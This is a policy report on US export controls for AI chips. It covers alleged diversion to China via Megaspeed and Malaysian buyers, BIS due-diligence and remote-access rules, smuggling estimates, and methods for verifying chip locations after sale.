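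Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying. In her opening statement, she said he had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang answered that his earlier statements were truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

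Nvidia's CEO said in his opening statement that, to the best of his belief, the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it believed was sending them on to China or was likely to do so, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Because the statement is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true whether the company checked its buyers thoroughly or hardly at all. The New York Times reported that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance.

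His description of the supply chain fits a rack that passes from a server maker to a dealer and then to an unknown buyer, but it does not fit Megaspeed. Nvidia had approved Megaspeed as a partner and inspected its boxes, and Jensen Huang had met its executives. If chips leaked from Megaspeed, they leaked from a customer Nvidia knew.

Teter's testimony suggests that Nvidia knew a good deal about its customers. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter "knew all the answers" and in many cases described customers and their ties to the Chinese government in detail. But Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that lawmakers also came away believing that nobody ran export compliance. According to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, Jensen Huang had said Teter was in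 charge, and Teter said he wasn't. These are lawmakers' summaries of closed sessions, and most of the speakers were already critical of Nvidia. Still, members of both parties described the same gap in oversight, which would explain how a company could block a customer in June and not notice deliveries to it in November.

Nvidia has also resisted requirements that would have made it learn more about its customers. Semafor reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that officials drafting terms for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips.

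Nvidia has since changed its stance, at least formally. It has created positions for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and begun to require some customers to run tracking software. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, and a person familiar with them told NPR that the company is not a target.

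### The rack in Shanghai

The Blackwell rack that a Shanghai company pledged for a loan is the best-documented case of a restricted machine in China, and the closest thing to a public test of tracing by serial number.

Bloomberg took the rack's serial number from the loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. The database listed the maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the 72-chip GB300 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, citing company policy. Bloomberg published its findings on 27 November 2026. On 30 November, Gigabyte said at a press conference that it had looked up the serial numbers and found a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

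Gigabyte held the record all along and could easily have searched it, but nobody had a reason to look the number up until it appeared in a Chinese loan file about a year later. On the day of the sale, nothing in Gigabyte's files looked wrong. The company says that the rack was a sample unit, that it had the necessary export permits and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Gigabyte then made further small shipments to the same buyer.

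If the number in the loan file is genuine, a rack that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia in late 2025 was in Shanghai, or at least on a Shanghai borrower's books, by November 2026. Bloomberg did not inspect the machine, so the evidence for its location is paperwork. The rack's number also does not confirm that all 72 chips are still inside. Gigabyte has not named the buyer, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the first sale.

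Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack got to Shanghai. The Malaysian buyer may have shipped it there, sold it to someone who did, or lost it. According to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte says the buyer is not one of the seven Southeast Asian firms that the US had just blacklisted. That weakens any link to Megaspeed. However, the Shanghai borrower describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers, and Bloomberg connects the data center to Alice Huang, though it says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there. Gigabyte has asked the buyer for an explanation. Malaysia, which has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, has asked Nvidia to name its buyers there.

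A second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips in its filings. It gave model names that pointed to Gigabyte but no serial numbers, and without those Bloomberg could not trace the servers any further. If each server holds eight chips, that is 256 chips, more than three times as many as in the rack that could be traced.

A customs record contained an earlier clue. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was in the range for servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Chinese officials had no reason to raise an alarm, since China does not ban the import of these chips. A commercial firm, Big Trade Data, held a copy of the record. The evidence is circumstantial, because neither a price nor a product code identifies a chip.

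The fullest list of the equipment is also in China, in a central-bank credit registry that records equipment borrowers use to secure financing. Reuters reviewed dozens of the registry's filings and found up to 764 AI servers and modules, valued at $270 million, that companies linked to Alice Huang had financed. Much of this equipment was listed at the Shanghai site. HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes that the records do not establish whether the servers contained prohibited chips, or when and how they entered the country. The registry exists to protect lenders from borrowers who pledge the same server twice, and lenders have no reason to ask whether a server had a US license.

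### Prosecutions

Criminal cases offer better evidence than press reports because prosecutors can compel banks and companies to hand over records. But an indictment is only one side's account until the defendant pleads guilty or is convicted.

In August 2025, US prosecutors accused two people in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, of sending hundreds of H100s and other Nvidia chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Their company, ALX Solutions, got more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. The paperwork for more than 20 shipments listed freight agents in Southeast Asia as the recipients, but the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong. US officials could not find the supposed Singapore recipient of one $28.4 million shipment. The shipping and payment records that showed the mismatch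 were held in different places, and the charges came nearly three years after the alleged exports began. Super Micro says it strictly follows export rules and is cooperating.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro with diverting $510 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro builds the servers and keeps the records of who received them, so a registry that relied on server makers to report their own sales would have depended on the honesty of people like the accused. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers with Blackwell chips. In early December 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily still described both cases as charges, with no verdicts.

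The joint statement of November 2026 counts 17 defendants in six US investigations during the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. These numbers depend on enforcement as much as on smuggling, so a rise in cases may mean that more chips are being smuggled or that more agents are investigating.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody knows how many controlled chips are smuggled into China, and published estimates vary widely. The best known is the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports of individual deals and guesses about the black market instead of sales data. Even the average of 200 controlled chips a year for each Chinese seller is an estimate. At that average, it would take 700 sellers to move 140,000 chips, so the total depends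 heavily on how many sellers there are and how many large deals have gone unreported.

The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The same report gives a Chinese price of roughly $420,000 to $490,000 for a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip. If the whole $1 billion had been spent on these servers, it would have bought between 16,000 and 19,000 chips. At that rate, 65,000 to 76,000 chips would reach China in a year, about half of CNAS's median estimate and well inside its range.

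The agreement is weaker than it looks. The annual figure is too low because the Financial Times counted only deals that its reporters could document. It is also inflated by the choice of quarter, which came just after Washington had banned exports of the H20 to China and so pushed buyers toward smuggled goods.

The scheme alleged in the March 2026 indictment could by itself account for nearly a tenth of CNAS's median estimate for a whole year. Chinese buyers were paying about 50 percent above US prices, which implies a US price of around $300,000 for an eight-chip server. At that price, $510 million buys about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. This is a rough estimate, because the servers may have held other chips at other prices. The 50,000 chips reportedly missing from Nvidia's disclosure on Megaspeed would be more than a third of CNAS's median, but their absence from the disclosure doesn't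 show that they went to China.

These estimates all rely on evidence from the Chinese end of the supply chain, namely sellers, contracts and seizures, so they miss whatever was well hidden. Another method would be to take the number of chips Nvidia has shipped and subtract those that owners can show they have. Nvidia knows how many it has shipped, but no company or government has the second number.

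## What must chipmakers find out about their buyers under US rules?

US export law forbids certain exports without a license, but it does not require a chipmaker to know where all its chips are. Some of the prohibitions apply only when the seller knows something about the buyer, such as that a Chinese company will end up using the chips. How much Nvidia or a server maker has to find out therefore depends largely on how the law defines knowledge.

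### When a seller counts as knowing

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. A sales manager who thinks a Malaysian dealer will very probably send its servers on to Shenzhen has knowledge in the legal sense, even without seeing a shipping document.

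A red flag is a sign that a sale is not what the buyer claims. BIS has published examples for decades, such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product, a buyer who won't discuss the end use, or a freight agent named as the final recipient. A seller that notices one has to resolve the concern before shipping, apply for a license or drop the sale. The ALX shipments had at least two red flags, since the recipients were freight agents in Southeast Asia and the payments came from China and Hong Kong.

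BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. Ignorance that the seller arranged is a weak defense, but honest ignorance is a better one because the long-standing guidance lets a seller rely on what a customer tells it when there are no red flags. Jensen Huang's statement to senators that Nvidia had never supplied a buyer it believed was diverting chips fits this standard closely. But a company that asks few questions finds few red flags. BIS has responded since 2025 by specifying questions that sellers must ask and, in November 2026, by counting a refusal to answer against the seller.

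Anyone who ships an H100 to Shanghai without a license breaks US export rules, whatever they believed about the buyer, because the license requirement depends on the destination. What the seller knows about the buyer matters when the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement.

Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a seller has also needed a license to supply AI chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, so a seller has to trace ownership as well as check the delivery address. The bureau issued further guidance on ultimate parents in May 2026.

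Sellers must also check names against the Entity List, though ownership matters less here. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, if a seller discovers that its buyer is an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, that is a red flag but does not automatically bar the sale.

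### Chip sellers and cloud companies

A chip seller runs KYC checks on its buyer before handing over a machine, and has little power over the machine afterwards. A cloud company that runs KYC checks keeps the machine and can cut off a tenant at any time. It can also see how many chips a tenant is using, which the chip's manufacturer normally can't.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest customers, as banks check account holders, and report high-risk ones. The requirement would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time so that most customers would never notice it. They argued that controls on cloud access could be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a government could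 limit or suspend a customer's use of computing power.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an order he had signed in 2021.

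A related proposal under the same 2023 order would have required US companies to report to BIS every quarter on training runs of more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed in 16-bit operations. This proposal was also still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

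BIS concluded in 2009 that cloud services fall outside export control because providing computing capacity is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company ships no goods and transmits no software or technology to its customer. In May 2025 BIS departed slightly from this position. A policy statement, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, made it a red flag to supply AI chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese-headquartered customers, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. Most lawyers thought renting ordinary capacity to a Chinese company was still legal.

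### Foundries and packagers

The January 2025 due diligence rule covers chip manufacturing, where a customer can lie to a foundry about what a design is for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, after a chip it had made for Sophgo appeared to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

BIS responded by presuming that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a top-class AI chip, which would need a license for many customers, unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. The rule offered three ways to do this. The designer could be approved by BIS or hold the provisional status of "authorized". The foundry could package the chip itself and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well below the H100's 80 billion. Or a packager on a BIS list could make the same attestation. Because two of these options depend on the transistor count, BIS explains in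 detail how to estimate it.

Authorized designers must give the foundry information about themselves and their customers, which the foundry reports quarterly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a BIS (2026) rule that took effect in April, designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status, and applicants may then count as authorized for 180 days.

The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, other restricted country groups or the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries described below. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a side effect on Israel, which is not suspected of being a route to China. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied country groups can be "authorized",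 so an Israeli startup without approval faces immediate disruption.

The quarterly report is the useful part for a registry because it would give the government a record of obscure designers' chips around the time they are made. It does not track those chips to their buyers, and it helps little with Nvidia, whose identity is already known.

### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for some chip sales to China case by case, after years of refusing them by default. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which includes Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, but not Blackwell.

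The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cover American supply as well as security. An applicant must certify how many units it has already shipped in the United States, that enough are available there, and that the export won't delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China and the other restricted destinations may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in total computing power. For example, a chipmaker that had delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers could send at most 200,000 to those destinations.

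An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips and confirm their performance. The Chinese buyer must have its own know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the applicant must list the remote end users in the eight jurisdictions the rule names. That list resembles a requirement that Nvidia's general counsel reportedly called a deal-killer while officials were drafting terms.

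On paper, BIS asks for more information about a Chinese company that legally buys H200s than about a German company that buys much faster Blackwell chips. This makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, but a seller put off by the paperwork for China can sell elsewhere, which leaves less information on record about who buys the chips.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first to require chip sellers to ask systematically about their customers' customers. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

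The main rule is a new "end-use control", a license requirement based on what the buyer will do with the goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data center that will give Chinese or other restricted companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. The regulation sets the threshold for a significant volume at more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), summed over all the chips concerned.

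To turn that into chips, divide by the TPP of one chip. With a round 16,000 for the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

An H100's exact score is 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data center over the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same threshold in terms of other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
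| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200-class chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300-class chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks is a small installation. The 758 H100s would draw about half a megawatt, not counting the rest of their servers, whereas the May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. But the threshold applies only to the chips that restricted companies can use, regardless of the data center's size, so an operator with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company stays below it.

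TPP measures computing speed, so the rule limits how fast a tenant can compute, not its total computation. A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s for a year would stay under the limit, while one that rented 800 for a week would apparently exceed it. The limit still constrains the training of large models. At their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that BIS in 2024 wanted companies to report.

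Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that a physical or digital network lets them share resources and balance work as one. For example, two linked sites that each offer a Chinese company 400 H100s provide about 12.7 million TPP in total.

#### Knowing the customer's customers

Suppose a server maker sells racks to a neocloud in Spain. Under Note 3 to the new control, BIS expects the server maker to obtain enough information about the Spanish company's own KYC checks and be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover whether any tenant is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Holland & Knight think this goes beyond the usual ultimate-parent test, because a Chinese investor can control a company without owning most of it. BIS added the control criterion to stop Chinese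 groups from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

If the neocloud refuses or cannot answer, that is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the server maker resolves it before shipping. This is the rule's biggest change to the old standard, because until November a seller could ship as long as it had heard nothing suspicious, and now it may need a license if it gets no answer. The server maker can rebut the presumption, presumably with other evidence such as a contract showing that one Spanish bank uses the whole site.

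The questions also cover tenants' clients. In the rule's preamble, BIS counts access as restricted if a tenant from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)). So a French developer's use of the Spanish site may count as restricted access because of its clients in Shenzhen.

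A seller that concludes it needs no license must still notify the buyer that a later switch to restricted use would need BIS authorization, and that the buyer must follow BIS's KYC guidance. Whoever holds the chips is then responsible for getting that authorization. If the neocloud signs up a Chinese tenant two years later and crosses the threshold, it must get the license, even if it had no part in the original export. A chipmaker has no express duty to keep watching after delivery, although the National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would spot such a change. Any later order from the same neocloud would raise the same questions again.

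BIS also restricted the "de minimis" allowance, under which US rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign-made product. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies cannot use the allowance if they know of a restricted end use, so mounting Nvidia chips in a Taiwanese server does not exempt the chips.

The data center control excludes only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. The system must do nothing else, and the company using the exclusion must file a report with BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. The exclusion may therefore quickly cover fewer systems as retailers build such models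 into their recommendations.

#### A dispute about the past

Data centers already serving restricted companies must hold a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS now claims that part of this business was never legal, which may be a more serious problem for some data centers.

The 2023 headquarters test covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now reads those words to include a data center where such an entity had remote use of more than 50 percent of the computing power, and it invites companies that have violated the rule to report themselves. The 2023 test has no minimum size. A site with 100 H100s that rented 60 to one Chinese company would come under it, at a twelfth of the new threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s that rented 800 to one such company would come only under the new rule.

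Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 supports the opposite view. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, which suggests it thought it needed the extra powers. The dispute matters for Megaspeed because its deal with Alibaba's Apex was for computing power abroad. If Apex was the main user of a site, BIS could now argue that the chips needed a license from the start. But a court might decide that companies were entitled to rely on what BIS had told them.

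#### Five more countries

BIS now requires a license to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the end user is. This brings the number of countries under this requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But most sales to the United Arab Emirates have a presumption of approval, and they need no license when BIS has approved every end user in advance.

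The license requirement would have changed the Megaspeed case more than any of the KYC duties. After Nvidia's internal ban, $800 million of hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Those shipments would have legally required a license application naming Megaspeed, which was already under investigation.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if someone files monthly reports. Katten says the recipient files them, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor does. The second reading fits the contents better, since the report describes a transaction. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its export classification, the TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS would learn of a sale made on 1 December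 2026 by 4 January 2027. That delay is about half the longest one in the CNAS draft.

### How much of a registry this makes

BIS now receives, or can demand, a good part of what a registry of shipments would hold.

| Record | What it contains | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Buyer, end user, destination, quantity, TPP | BIS |
| Monthly report for US-owned recipients in the five countries | Parties, ultimate parents, end users, product, TPP, quantity, date | BIS |
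| Foundry's quarterly report | Chips made for authorized designers | BIS |
| Remote-user list for H200-class sales | Remote end users in eight jurisdictions | BIS |
| Recommender-system report | Use of the exclusion | BIS |
| Data center's KYC information | Screening of tenants, including their ownership | Seller, for BIS on request |

For Malaysia, the license files and monthly reports together should cover every lawful new sale of AI chips, with names and quantities. An analyst could use them to find the total TPP that each Malaysian company has bought since November 2026. But nobody designed these filings as a single database, and they fall under separate sections of the regulations.

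Coverage is much worse in most of Europe. A German cloud company with no restricted owners or tenants can buy 50,000 Blackwell chips without a license. If the servers leave from an American port, the exporter files an ordinary customs declaration. If they ship directly from a factory in Taiwan, the US government may receive no filing at all. The seller would keep the German company's KYC information, and BIS would see it only if it asked.

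Sales inside the United States still produce no export record. The new license requirement also does not cover chips in American data centers, because they have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have partly closed this gap.

The monthly reports don't identify individual chips. An investigator with the serial number from the Shanghai rack would still have had to ask Gigabyte which customer bought it, although BIS would now have a short list of Malaysian buyers to compare with the answer. No general rule requires anyone to report chips that fail, go missing or move between two buildings of the same owner, and the Chip Security Act would only partly fill this gap. A foreign data center that rents the equivalent of 700 H100s to Chinese tenants has to show its seller that it checked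 those tenants, but doesn't have to send BIS their names.

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required more records. It would have imposed a worldwide license requirement, with exceptions for allies and for orders up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s. Sellers would have collected certifications and sent BIS shipment notices (Hogan Lovells, 2025). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that large cloud companies with "universal" approval would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Checking that percentage would have required a count of each company's chips by country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed it from the regulations.

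### What industry objects to

Chip companies opposed the Diffusion Rule as too broad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered mainstream computing products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. BIS has largely conceded this point. The November rule targets five countries and large Chinese tenants, and does not cover most other trade.

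Most objections to the new rule are that companies cannot comply with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer set out the difficulties for operators. An operator has to measure the TPP available to restricted customers across all its linked sites, and BIS has not clearly said whether to add unrelated customers together. If two Chinese startups rent 400 H100s each, the operator needs a license if their combined 12.7 million TPP counts, but not if each startup's 6.3 million is counted separately. Existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask about its tenants' clients, so it may have to renegotiate them, and the tenants may then have to renegotiate with their own customers.

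Counting chips seems easier than tracing ownership. Cloud companies already bill tenants for the chips allocated to them, and BIS could settle the question of adding customers together in one sentence. Investors can hide behind nominees, but banks face the same problem and still have to check who owns their customers.

The clause about companies that merely provide AI models to Chinese customers is hard to apply, because a large AI developer may have millions of users and can't trace the ultimate parent of each one. Read literally, the clause could require a European cloud company to apply for a license because one of its tenants sells chatbot subscriptions to an office in Shanghai. BIS may intend something narrower, but the preamble, as the law firms describe it, sets no minimum number of Chinese customers.

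Supporters of the rule answer that the burden is necessary to close a route that Chinese companies were openly using. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on those grounds in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed are the strongest argument for the KYC duty, because a seller that had to collect a customer's tenant checks before each shipment would have had to ask about Apex.

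But a dishonest data center can write a false KYC file, and BIS does not expressly require the seller to verify it. The duty will work best on companies that are careless or would rather not know. It may also annoy honest cloud companies, which would be giving information about their tenants to a supplier that deals with their competitors.

The most immediate complaint is about timing. Existing data centers must have a license by 17 February, not just a pending application, and BIS has not explained what happens to operators still waiting for a decision. It also has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power that puts an existing site under this deadline, although the 12 million TPP threshold is the natural reading. Companies can raise these questions in comments on the rule, due by 19 January.

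## How can a chipmaker keep track of chips after the sale?

No general US rule requires chipmakers to track their products after delivery, but they have several ways to do so. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods of checking on exported chips that they think companies or officials could have running within about a year. They rate site visits, recalls of randomly chosen chips and signal timing as highly effective, and checks on shipping documents as weak. These ratings are their judgments, since few of the methods have a track record with AI chips.

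### Ownership checks

The chipmaker, or a firm it hires, searches company filings and other public records for links between a buyer and restricted companies. Specialized software does much of the searching, so each check costs little. A good check can expose a front company before any chips ship. Checks work poorly on new companies, which have hardly any filings to search. Megaspeed would have had hardly any when Nvidia approved it.

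Avellar and Grunewald regard this as a way to screen buyers before export and don't think it can monitor them afterwards. A chipmaker could extend it a little by rechecking its customers whenever the Entity List or a company register changes. That might catch a Malaysian cloud company with a new majority shareholder in Beijing, but it would not catch a Malaysian-owned company that secretly sells its servers to a smuggler, because the company's ownership stays the same.

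### Contract clauses

A sales contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. If Nvidia wants some control over the fourth owner of a server, it has to require the server maker to include certain terms in its own sales contracts, and to require each later buyer to do the same. These terms, called flow-down clauses, can forbid resale to certain countries, require owners to report any resale, or give the seller a right to inspect.

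The clauses are easy to write but hard to enforce. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer had accepted one, but the clause helped Gigabyte demand an explanation only after Bloomberg found the rack listed in a Shanghai loan file.

The terms also become harder to enforce as the supply chain gets longer. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which usually sell to resellers instead of end customers. Nvidia could plausibly hold these three large companies to their contracts, but the resellers are many small firms around the world, and Nvidia may not know their names. Under US law, even a foreign reseller is liable for diversion because export rules apply to the goods wherever they go, though Nvidia and the server makers are liable only if they knew of the reseller's plans.

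A reporting clause could give the chipmaker information it would not otherwise get. Nvidia's agreement for its AI software already includes one, which requires customers to report in writing any known or suspected use outside the terms. Smugglers would not report themselves under a similar clause for hardware, but an honest distributor might report a suspicious reseller. But sellers have a reason not to want such reports, because a report could give them the legal "knowledge" that bars further sales without a license.

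Nvidia has more power through its control over supply. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as US controls tightened. If the server makers complied, Nvidia can influence other companies' sales. It could presumably have used the same influence to stop the late deliveries to Megaspeed.

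### Serial numbers and warranty requests

A chipmaker or server maker can compare each warranty request with its sales records. If it sold a server to a company in Kuala Lumpur and a company in Chengdu asks for a repair, the seller can ask how the machine got there. This takes little extra work, since the seller already has both sets of records. Bloomberg and Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack in much the same way.

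The method depends on chips breaking, and they may break less often than people thought. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, far below CNAS's estimate of 5 percent. At the lower rate, a diverted 72-chip rack has only a 28 percent chance of losing even one chip in a year. A diverted cluster of 1,000 chips would lose four or five. (The lower rate would also make a registry easier to maintain. If nobody recorded replacements, about one serial number in 75 would be wrong after three years, instead of one in seven.)

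A company that knows its chips were smuggled can avoid making a warranty claim by paying an independent repair shop or buying spares, so warranty matching is best at finding owners who don't know, such as companies that bought their servers second-hand. These owners can be useful witnesses because they have no reason to hide who sold them the servers.

### Visits after delivery

In an inspection, someone from the chipmaker, BIS or an auditing firm goes to the data center, reads serial numbers and compares them with a list. The inspector doesn't have to check every machine. If 5 percent of the servers at a large site are missing, an inspector who looks for 59 servers picked at random from the list has about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls below half.

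These figures assume that the list is right, the inspector picks the sample and the servers are real. A US indictment gives reason to doubt the last assumption. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who accompanies the inspectors, examining the labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works.

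Inspectors also often lack an up-to-date list of chips to check against, because BIS's license files record purchases, not current stock. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from "validated end users", data center operators that it has approved in advance, but other operators have no general duty to keep such logs. A visit also reveals little about machines that nobody has unpacked, as Nvidia found at Megaspeed.

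In-person inspections take a lot of labor, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper. Staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. The unexpected instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated fake. Fixed cameras can be placed so that each is in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it.

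Avellar and Grunewald also like a method that CNAS suggested in 2023, in which BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office by an established carrier. Staff would examine the chip and return it. If the chip was in Shenzhen when the request arrived, the owner would have to bring it back across a border within that time.

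The recall method avoids travel costs, but embassies would need secure storage and people trained to recognize a counterfeit GPU. The method would also need a registry from which to choose serial numbers. Each request tests only one chip, so a company that had sold 5 percent of its chips would have a 95 percent chance of passing. The evidence that data centers can swap chips easily comes from A100s and H100s. Removing one GPU from a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack would probably be more disruptive.

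### Attestation

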